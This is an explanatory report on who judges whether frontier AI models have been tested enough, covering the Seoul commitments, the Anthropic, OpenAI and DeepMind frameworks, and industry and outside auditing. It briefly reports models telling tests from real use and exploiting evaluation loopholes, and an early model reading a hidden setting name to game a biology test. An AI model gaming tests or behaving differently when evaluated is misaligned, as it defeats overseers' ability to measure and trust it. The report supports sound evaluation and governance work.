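# Who decides whether a frontier AI model has been tested enough

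## What does it mean to decide that a model has been tested enough?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Before releasing one, its developer normally runs model evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, what it tends to do and what a determined user can make it do. The tests discussed here look for dangerous abilities, chiefly helping with biological or chemical weapons, breaking into computer systems and automating AI research. Developers and governments now broadly agree that such testing should come before release, but they disagree on how much is enough, and no single body decides. Developers, their industry forum, outside auditors, government AI safety institutes, the US federal executive, the European Union, US states and the courts each give an answer.

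Each of these bodies is an interpreter, meaning that it says what the duty or promise to test requires in practice. Testing is "adequate" here if an interpreter accepts it as enough to support a decision to develop, use or release a model. Interpreters are still needed because the science of testing is immature. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models itself, yet its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the field as too young for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Testing has since become harder. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can escape notice before release.

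### How testing before release became an expectation

Evaluators have several methods. The cheapest is a set of questions graded by software. Agent evaluations give the model tools and a task with many steps, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model or break its safeguards against harmful use, such as refusal training and filters. Human uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search. AISI uses all four methods but warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because they do not reflect how people use a model.

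Developers began publicly promising this kind of testing in 2023. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, proposed that developers publish in advance which dangers they would test for and how they would respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the first such policy to September of that year. In these policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, a developer promises to strengthen its safeguards or hold a model back if the model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. That November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before deployment, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

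The promise spread at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the UK government highlighted the inclusion of Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, holds an unofficial copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories undertake to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable without mitigation, and to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in France. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, they promise not to develop or deploy the model at all.

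That last promise is strong, but the commitments leave most decisions to the signatory. Each organisation sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" that may include its home government, and considers the results of outside evaluators "as appropriate". It also explains how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its risk assessments. The commitments are voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them and nobody appointed to rule on whether a signatory has kept them.

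Governments meant to narrow that freedom. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed, as the Seoul summit closed, to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. By METR's count, twenty developers had signed the commitments and twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks still differed in their thresholds, how often developers test, and the margin developers leave between a test result and the threshold. Most frameworks gave no explicit figure for tolerable risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

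### The judgements inside "adequate"

A developer that promises adequate testing has, knowingly or not, promised an answer to at least nine questions.

1. Which models? AISI concentrates on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, takes training compute as a rough guide, and concedes that this could miss others that pose a risk. A new flagship is an easy case. An older model that gains web search or a fine-tuning service is a harder one.

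2. Which dangers? Most frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and some form of autonomy. METR notes that NVIDIA's adds unlawful discrimination at scale and Cohere's adds child sexual exploitation. A model can pass every test on one list without ever meeting the tests on another.

3. How much elicitation? Elicitation is the effort that testers make to bring out a model's full ability, for example with tools, careful prompting or extra training. Too little of it makes a capable model look harmless. METR found commitments to it in seven of the twelve frameworks.

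4. What threshold? Ability grows by degrees, and a threshold cuts the scale at one point. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, compares the problem to asking how many hot days make a heatwave. Some developers choose a number: xAI's framework, as it stood in December 2025, required its system to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted biology and chemistry queries. Microsoft preferred descriptions in words, for their flexibility. Either way the developer still owes an account of why a given result means safety, and *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* makes the complaint that developers usually leave that account out.

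5. Who tests? The developer knows the model best and also bears the cost of a delayed launch. An outside tester has more independence, and a state body may hold secret information about real attackers.

6. With what access? Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access, where testers send prompts and read outputs, from grey-box access to some of the model's internal workings and white-box access to all of them. Deeper access can reveal abilities that prompting misses. It also gives testers more to leak. Information about the model matters too, such as what its training data contained and what the developer's own tests found.

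7. For how long? The EU's voluntary Code of Practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, whereas the outside evaluators of two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, had about a week. With three weeks or less, Charnock and colleagues argue, testers usually cannot design new tests or rerun the ones that failed.

8. Before which event? Public release is the customary deadline. But a company's own staff may use a model long before the public does, and thieves can steal a model that nobody has released.

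9. When to stop? AISI has piloted a ladder. Automated tests take a few days; a worrying result triggers one to two weeks of partly manual work; a worrying result there triggers several weeks with full expert red teaming. Stopping on the lowest rung is sound only if cheap tests rarely miss what expensive ones would catch, which AISI lists as an open question. A developer can also stop by assuming the worst. In 2025 several of them could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

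### How a counting rule can settle the verdict

Much smaller choices than these nine can also decide an outcome. Suppose a developer tests its model on 100 dangerous tasks and has promised stronger safeguards if the score reaches 50%. The model solves 40 tasks, tries and fails at 40, and refuses to attempt the other 20.

| How the developer counts the 20 refusals | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
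| As failures | 40 ÷ 100 | 40% | Pass |
| As successes | (40 + 20) ÷ 100 | 60% | Alarm |
| Leaves them out | 40 ÷ 80 | 50% | Alarm, but a pass if the promise had been "exceeds 50%" |

The data are the same in every row, so whoever chooses how to count refusals determines the verdict. None of the rules is absurd. Counting refusals as failures measures what an ordinary user would get from the released product. Counting them as successes accounts for users who get around the refusals, or thieves who steal the model and train it not to refuse, but it assumes that the model could have solved every task it declined. Leaving refusals out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the ones it attempted.

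A tester with enough access can replace the assumption with a measurement by running the 20 tasks again on a version of the model that does not refuse. If that version solves at least ten, its score reaches 50% and triggers the alarm. OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for a version that almost never refuses. A tester who can't run such a version can still publish the refusals next to the score. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reported observing no refusals from an unreleased OpenAI model that scored 52.0% on a 322-question virology test, so that score would be the same however refusals were counted.

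### Where the authority to interpret comes from

Interpretive authority is the standing to have others follow one's reading of the testing norm. It has four sources, and an interpreter can have much of one and little of the others.

Legal power is the most familiar kind of authority. A regulator or court can attach consequences to its judgment even if the developer disagrees. Expertise works by persuasion. A developer may adopt an evaluator's method because the evaluator clearly knows more about viruses or network intrusion. Acceptance by peers matters when a practice is so common that a company would have to explain leaving it out, and published frameworks are now nearly that common among the leading developers.

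Control of access to the model is easier to overlook. Before release, the developer has almost all of this control unless a law requires otherwise. In an early example, Politico reported in late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly, that three of the four developers had not yet given the British institute the access they had agreed to at Bletchley. The institute had government backing and one of the largest evaluation teams in the world, but these were of little use without access to the models.

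These sources explain who gets a hearing. The most useful account of how an interpretation then becomes ordinary practice comes from international law. *How Is International Human Rights Law Enforced?*, by the lawyer Harold Koh (1999), describes a process with three phases. Governments, campaigners and companies argue over a norm in some forum, the forum produces an interpretation of what the norm requires, and domestic institutions internalise that interpretation so that people follow it without supervision. Koh grades the ways conduct can match a rule. It may match by coincidence, or people may conform when convenient, comply to gain rewards or avoid penalties, or obey because they have made the rule part of their own values. He uses seat belts as an example. Fines, fear of injury, public slogans and a sense of being law-abiding all encouraged people to wear them, and eventually manufacturers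 built cars that sound an alarm until the driver buckles up.

Testing has gone partway through the process Koh describes. METR promoted the norm, the summits gave it a forum, and a developer whose release procedure cannot go forward without test results has built something like the seat-belt alarm. The fit is imperfect because Koh was writing about states and human rights, and he concedes that the process works only sporadically. Companies pose a further difficulty, because a developer can thoroughly internalise an interpretation of the norm that it wrote for itself.

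### Measuring how far a reading binds

Comparing interpreters also requires a measure of binding force, or how far a reading obliges a developer. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) provides three parts of such a measure. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret and apply the rule. The three can vary independently.

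The scheme deliberately leaves out enforcement, because hardly any international institution is backed by a sovereign that can force compliance. But frontier developers are companies, which states can fine or shut out of a market, so the measure needs a fourth part, sanction, which covers what happens to a developer that ignores the reading.

Precision is the part that most easily misleads, because it doesn't determine how strongly a rule binds. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was fairly precise, but its parties deliberately made it not legally binding. The Sherman Act, the basic American antitrust statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade" and barely defines the phrase. It still binds firms strongly, because courts have the authority to interpret the phrase and have built up precedents that define it. The Seoul commitments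 have neither the Final Act's precision nor the Sherman Act's legal force.

| | Helsinki Final Act | Sherman Act | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | None in law | Full | Voluntary |
| Precision | Moderate to high | Low | Low on thresholds and methods |
| Delegation | Little | High, to the courts | None |
| Sanction | Political only | Criminal penalties and damages | None in the text |

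A precise rule is not necessarily a strict one. Abbott and colleagues point out that "drive slowly" may slow traffic more than a limit of 55 miles per hour, if drivers normally do 50 and take "slowly" to mean 40. Similarly, a careful developer could test for longer if told to test thoroughly than if told to test for five days. A detailed rule also leaves little to decide for whoever applies it, so high precision may go with low delegation, as *The Concept of International Delegation* observes.

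Vague wording therefore gives power to whoever interprets it, and who that is depends on how authority is delegated. Under the Sherman Act, it is the courts. Abbott and colleagues observe that where courts and agencies are weak or seldom used, the actors an imprecise norm is meant to govern most often interpret it themselves. Under the Seoul commitments, those actors are the developers.

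## What do developers' own frameworks count as enough testing?

Developers set out what they count as enough testing in their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the strongest public models, each have one. Anthropic last amended its Responsible Scaling Policy on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind last amended its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document on its legal duties but kept the Preparedness Framework as its foundation.

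All three companies identify a danger, set a threshold, run tests and then apply safeguards, but they differ in how much of this they decide in advance.

### From the danger to the decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the automation of research, especially AI research. For example, a model crosses the threshold for novel weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-2, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to design and deploy a weapon capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. According to the footnotes, such a team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and world-leading specialists number in the hundreds.

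Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, and it publishes its findings in a Risk Report every three to six months. It does not list the tests that would settle whether a model has crossed the threshold or set a numerical requirement for elicitation, because it considers the field too young to fix such details in advance. Internal experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then make "the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment". The officer also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means.

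If a model crosses CB-2, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against known weapons, extended to more kinds of use. It also recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that using the product or stealing the model would not make even well-resourced attackers significantly more likely to cause the kind of catastrophe CB-2 concerns. Anthropic does not commit to meeting that standard unilaterally.

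OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. A Critical model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without a human. High models need sufficient safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

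Reaching the top threshold therefore does not rule out a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released the model the same day. Before the release, it had encrypted its stored copies of the model, monitored all internal use involving tools, and paused internal work that did not comply with the new controls. It had also said that only a group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity functions at first. Whether this was enough depends on how much assurance the safeguards must provide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify how much is required, and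 concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise starts from capability levels at which a model, without additional mitigations, could pose a severe risk. Since the first version in 2024, the company has used early-warning evaluations, designed to raise an alert before a model reaches one of these levels. The April 2026 revision merged two of the dangers it covers, misaligned models and the automation of AI research. It also raised the security standard for models open to serious misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or terrorist groups. The company makes the final judgement itself, though it promises on its website to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the revision, welcomes the higher security standard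 but finds the new section on governance thin and outside accountability limited.

### How OpenAI counted Astra's refusals

A framework can set a threshold but leave the developer to decide how to apply it. When OpenAI tested Astra's biology skills, it had to decide how to count refusals, and it counted them as successes.

OpenAI runs four tests for the High threshold, all measuring whether a model can supply the practical laboratory knowledge that a novice lacks, such as how to work out why an experiment failed. For each test, it sets an "indicative threshold" based on how human experts perform. Because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biology questions, it uses automated detectors to find refusals and publishes a second score that counts them all as correct, which it describes as a conservative upper bound. SecureBio, which tested the model separately, excludes refusals from its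 scores. The last column below applies SecureBio's rule to OpenAI's tests, using figures calculated from the two published scores.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | Refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 60.2% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 43.1% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 86.4% |
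| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 57.0% |

The rule for counting refusals changes the result of one of the four tests, the tacit-knowledge test. Astra answered 38 of its 60 questions correctly and refused 16. If refusals count as failures, the model falls well short of the 80% threshold, but it passes under either of the other rules. OpenAI concluded that Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests and treated it as High as a precaution.

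This is a cautious reading, and OpenAI published enough for a reader to check it. Its drawback is that the adjusted score rises when a model becomes more reluctant to answer, even if it has learned no new biology. For this reason, OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in its reported scores to safety training. The strict rule also required little extra work in this case, because OpenAI describes the outcome as keeping the High safeguards in place, so it did not have to build new ones.

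A finding of Critical would have required more, and for those tests OpenAI handled refusals differently, reporting results from a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four tests of biological design. For example, it scored 0.40 on predicting how mutations alter a human protein, against a threshold of 0.60. But these thresholds have weaker support than the ones for High. OpenAI set them for the three new tests using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, plus a statistical baseline for one test, and it concedes that setting the numbers is difficult. The company also chose which older tests to retire, and is considering retiring two of the three High tests that Astra passed, because models may now score too well for them to be informative.

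### Why Mythos 5.2 stayed below the higher biology threshold

Anthropic's decision about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 depended on what it means for a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, the version for general use, but has fewer restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations must apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic already treated its recent models as meeting the lower threshold, CB-1, which covers models that can help people with basic training make known weapons. The open question was whether Mythos 5.2 met CB-2, which uses the "functionally substitute" test.

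The evidence was mixed. Teams used Mythos 5.2 on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders assessed their reports. According to system card passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Each scenario had 16 participants, and 13 in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only superficially relevant and treated small variations on existing work as novel.

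Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. It reads "substitute" as requiring the specialist's judgement as well as speed, so a fast model with poor judgement does not qualify. The time saved for a team has nearly doubled since September, which would look alarming if the threshold measured only that. Anthropic had applied the same reading before. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same verdict in September, with some uncertainty, and three weeks later its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 referred to weaknesses that the company had considered "disqualifying for CB-2".

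That reading fits the wording, and Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards closely and often critically, agreed with the result but objected to the method. He argued that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by feel, without stating what higher number would have crossed the threshold. He also doubted that such an exercise would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Without a stated number, a reader can check Anthropic's reasoning but can't predict its next verdict.

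Mowshowitz rejected outright Anthropic's verdict on the threshold for automated AI research. He cited METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly three times. Anthropic's threshold, however, is a doubling in the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities. In July the company had amended the rule to clarify that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace steady. A large speed-up inside the company is therefore compatible with Anthropic's verdict, partly because of this clarification, which Anthropic wrote four months earlier.

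### Who can change the rule

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments to the policy, and the board approves them. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission, but does not need the trust's consent. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list the changes. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and amended it four times between then and July.

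Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required a round of evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished a round three days late. It disclosed the lapse a year after the first policy, in its public log of revisions (Anthropic, 2026), and explained that the delay had given its teams time to improve elicitation. It also admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The October 2024 version extended the interval to six months because, the company said, the shorter deadline had led to rushed tests.

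The same amendment removed Anthropic's promises to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation and to leave a sixfold margin between its tests and the threshold. The margin was meant to let a model grow considerably before the next round of tests without becoming dangerous unnoticed. Anthropic instead had to match the effort of likely attackers and estimate informally how further development would change the results. By July 2026 it had also dropped the fixed interval for evaluations. It must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any it has already analysed.

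Each step has a sensible reason. A hurried test can miss an ability that a slower one would find, and nobody knew how to calculate a reliable sixfold margin. But Anthropic removed duties that an outsider could check with a calendar or a calculator, and the duties that replaced them depend on its own judgement. In April 2026, however, Anthropic gave the Trust power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

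A change in what a developer must do after a test matters as much as a change in the test itself. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed deployment only if either the model was sufficiently far from the next threshold or the company had put the required safeguards in place and reassessed it. The 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem: if a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

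Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has built or is about to build a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong arguments for safety, in which case it will match them. Neither situation covers the most likely case, a close race in which some rivals take fewer precautions. Anthropic could still pause in that case, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

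OpenAI's framework also has a competitor clause. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) noted how much this differed from the previous rule, under which OpenAI would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". The same revision moved political persuasion out of the framework and into the terms of service. Harmful manipulation has since returned as a risk category in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document for Californian and European law, which may cover risks that a developer has dropped from its own framework.

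Power to stop a release is similarly concentrated. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve a Risk Report without further approval. The board and the Trust must also approve it if the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks. At OpenAI, the board's committee can overturn the leadership's decisions. These bodies could halt a launch, but only the people who run or oversee the company can call on them. A framework by itself therefore scores low on obligation and delegation. A company that ignores its framework mainly damages its reputation, although California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

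### What a score can show

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the text of twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and how it governs that process. Even a company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score only 52%.

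That figure shows that a developer could raise its grade to a little over half of the maximum by copying its competitors. It cannot call criteria unrealistic when a competitor already meets them. The remaining marks require practices that no developer in the group had fully adopted. It is debatable whether those practices suit AI, since methods developed for industries with decades of accident data may not transfer to a technology that changes every few months.

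A framework's score is also weak evidence of how well a company tests, because a company could write an excellent framework and test carelessly, or write a vague one and test well. Specific commitments raise the score, but Anthropic has deliberately moved away from them because it expects them to go out of date. Scores also become outdated quickly, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks since the study appeared.

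### Should the developer decide?

The best argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they know things nobody else does. When OpenAI's staff read the records of one biology test, they found that some early versions of the model had used the name of a hidden setting, "single_true", to work out how many correct answers to look for. The flaw was one reason the company retired the test. An outsider who saw only the score would have missed it. Developers can also train a version that doesn't refuse requests, read the model's private reasoning and repeat a test overnight.

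Speed also matters because some risks begin before release. OpenAI restricted internal use of Astra as soon as it suspected the model might be Critical, before any regulator could have tested the finished product. Anthropic says it stopped asking its board to approve its most accurate tests in advance because they change so often.

But much of this is an argument for giving outsiders better access. OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of Astra trained not to refuse biology questions, which let SecureBio run demanding tests of its own. Developers can also use records and interviews to share what they know about how a test went wrong. It is harder for outsiders to match a developer's speed, because a developer that discovers a danger has to act before an outside panel meets. But a developer can have the power to stop work immediately without also having the power to decide, weeks later, that the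 work may resume.

Developers have a conflict of interest in deciding whether their own models have been tested enough, because they earn money from a release and lose ground to competitors during a delay. This can bias their judgment even if everyone acts in good faith. Testing involves dozens of small choices, such as how long to keep trying to bring out an ability, which experts to survey and when a weakness counts as disqualifying. If developers settle each doubtful choice slightly in favour of release, the combined bias can be large even though every choice looks reasonable.

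Developers can reply that they also have an interest in caution, since a disaster would ruin them, and that their staff act as a check. Anthropic shares the full text of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees, gives them channels for reporting violations and promises to protect them from retaliation. The decision on Astra's refusals shows that a developer will sometimes choose the stricter count. These restraints are real, but they work best when caution requires little sacrifice. None of the recent biology decisions shows what a developer does when a strict reading would postpone a major launch by months. Employees who object can alert colleagues and the board, but cannot overrule either.

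The conflict is worse because a company can also rewrite the rule, and so relax a promise shortly before it would have had to keep it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, partly defends the 2026 rewrite. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company will not keep, and it welcomes the new reports. But it notes that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting, and warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A public log of amendments makes such a retreat visible, which is more than the Seoul commitments require, but it deters a company only if somebody is prepared to react.

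Anthropic argues in its policy that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must make a case for safety and which of those cases are adequate. It warns that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. Until governments take on that role, it suggests, standards bodies and auditors could review the arguments under voluntary schemes. For now, Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The reviewers publish their disagreements, but the company still makes the decision.

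## How much weight do industry consensus and outside auditors carry?

Anthropic wants standards bodies to review safety arguments, but those bodies have produced few formal standards for frontier testing. The closest thing to an industry consensus therefore comes from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), through which competing developers publish shared safety practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Outside auditors are more varied, ranging from small non-profits such as METR to the consultancy Accenture.

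### What the Forum's members agree on

The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports in its own name, but they describe what various members do or have considered doing, so a practice can appear in a report before every member has adopted it. The Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) describes three ways to find out whether a model has a dangerous ability. A relative assessment compares the model with earlier ones, for example on biology questions. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts believe an attacker would need in order to cause serious harm, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a long stretch of a simulated attack with and without the model.

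A comparison costs much less than a simulation, so a developer can start with the comparison and run a simulation only if doubts remain, although the Forum accepts that practice is often less orderly. The developer can clear a new model by showing that it performs about as well as an older one that specific safeguards have already made safe, provided the new model gets the same safeguards. This saves a lot of work, but much depends on what "about as well" means. If a developer tolerates a gain of two points over the previous model each time, the fifth successor could score ten points above the last model that anyone studied in depth.

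The Forum wants every test to measure the ability it claims to measure. That takes proper elicitation, the same procedure for all the models compared, suitable baselines and an analysis that allows for statistical uncertainty. Testers should also separate what a model can't do from what it refuses to do, the distinction that decided the tacit-knowledge result for OpenAI's Astra. On timing, the Forum lists factors such as the type of danger, how much larger the next model will be and whether the developer could reverse a release. It also recommends some separation between the people who build a model and those who assess it.

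The developer chooses the method, and the Forum says that "any methodology that rigorously links evidence to safety conclusions may be equally valid". A company that spends ten hours on elicitation and one that spends a thousand can therefore both claim to follow emerging practice.

For the same reason, nobody can strictly hold a member to these reports. They contain descriptions and advice, so a member that never ran a threat simulation would not have broken any promise to the Forum. On the measure of binding force used here, the reports score zero for obligation, delegation and sanction. They are more precise about kinds of test than about how much testing to do.

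Statements of industry consensus still carry some weight, because a developer that tests without a baseline now has to explain why it departs from what its rivals call normal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that early norms of this kind can also shape what later regulation can realistically demand. But a description of members' practice is unlikely to go much beyond that practice. Even in combination, the twelve safety frameworks fell well short of the scoring study's criteria, and an industry consensus built from the same practices has most of the same shortfall.

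### What a formal standard would add

A formal standard differs from a Forum report in who approves it and how others can use it. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), national standards bodies vote on a draft. A standard written for certification contains requirements that an outside certifier can check one by one.

The best-known standards cover related subjects rather than how much testing a frontier model needs. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, specifies how an organisation should manage its AI work, but it sets no limits for scores on tests of a model's abilities, such as a virology test. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, also from 2023, is voluntary and covers all kinds of AI. The European Commission's first request to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act covered high-risk systems,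 such as those used in recruitment, rather than frontier models.

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that prescribed standards for outside testing did not yet exist. It warned that without them, assessors design their studies differently and the results are hard to compare. Government and private testers have since begun to fill this gap. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), an international network of government testing bodies completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, but its members were still discussing how to evaluate AI agents. Private evaluators have their own standard, AEF-1, which sets terms for their work with developers. METR, SecureBio and the research group Transluce were early adopters.

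AEF-1 covers the conditions under which an evaluator works, so a developer could meet all of them and still fail to test for the right danger. Standards for the tests themselves are harder to write while testing methods keep changing, and a rule set too early can backfire, as Anthropic's three-month deadline did.

### Checking a developer's tests or running new ones

The Forum distinguishes confirming a developer's work from testing a model independently, which it calls "robustness" assessment. Suppose a developer reports that a model falls just below its threshold for cyberattacks. An auditor confirming the result reruns the same tasks, checks the scoring and asks whether solving hacking puzzles is a fair measure of the ability to attack a real network. The auditor may also examine whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. An independent tester chooses different tasks without the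 developer's involvement, and may try to break the model's safeguards as a criminal would.

Confirming the developer's findings can expose a scoring error or an unjustified inference, but it starts from the developer's idea of what the danger is. Reviewing documents shows how the safeguards are meant to work, which may differ from how they work under attack. Independent testing can find a danger the developer never considered, but it takes more time, and outsiders who don't understand the model well may fail to bring out its abilities.

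Developers also hire outsiders for a third purpose, to supply expertise or extra staff for the company's own assessment. The Forum counts this as third-party assessment too, although these contractors are there to help produce the company's assessment, not to challenge it. In a system card, "external testing" may mean any of the three.

In its work for Anthropic, METR has mostly checked the company's own claims. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers a Risk Report from February, judges each major claim on whether Anthropic gave enough information, whether its reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. This lets an auditor accept a conclusion while criticising the argument for it.

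By November METR had publicly disagreed with part of a conclusion in Anthropic's August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is stronger evidence of independent judgement than any declaration of interests would be, but it is not a ruling, because Anthropic makes the final decision on its own thresholds.

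### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, offers a scale for how far to trust an auditor's conclusion. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as one in which a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously checks a developer's safety claims, and checks its practices against relevant standards. They grade audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

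| Level | Typical length | What the auditor gets | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment |
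| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any system or decision | Deception sophisticated enough to compromise the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels measure confidence, not safety, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor might add that it had reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure. The difference matters most if the company is careless or dishonest, because an AAL-1 auditor trusts most of what the company says.

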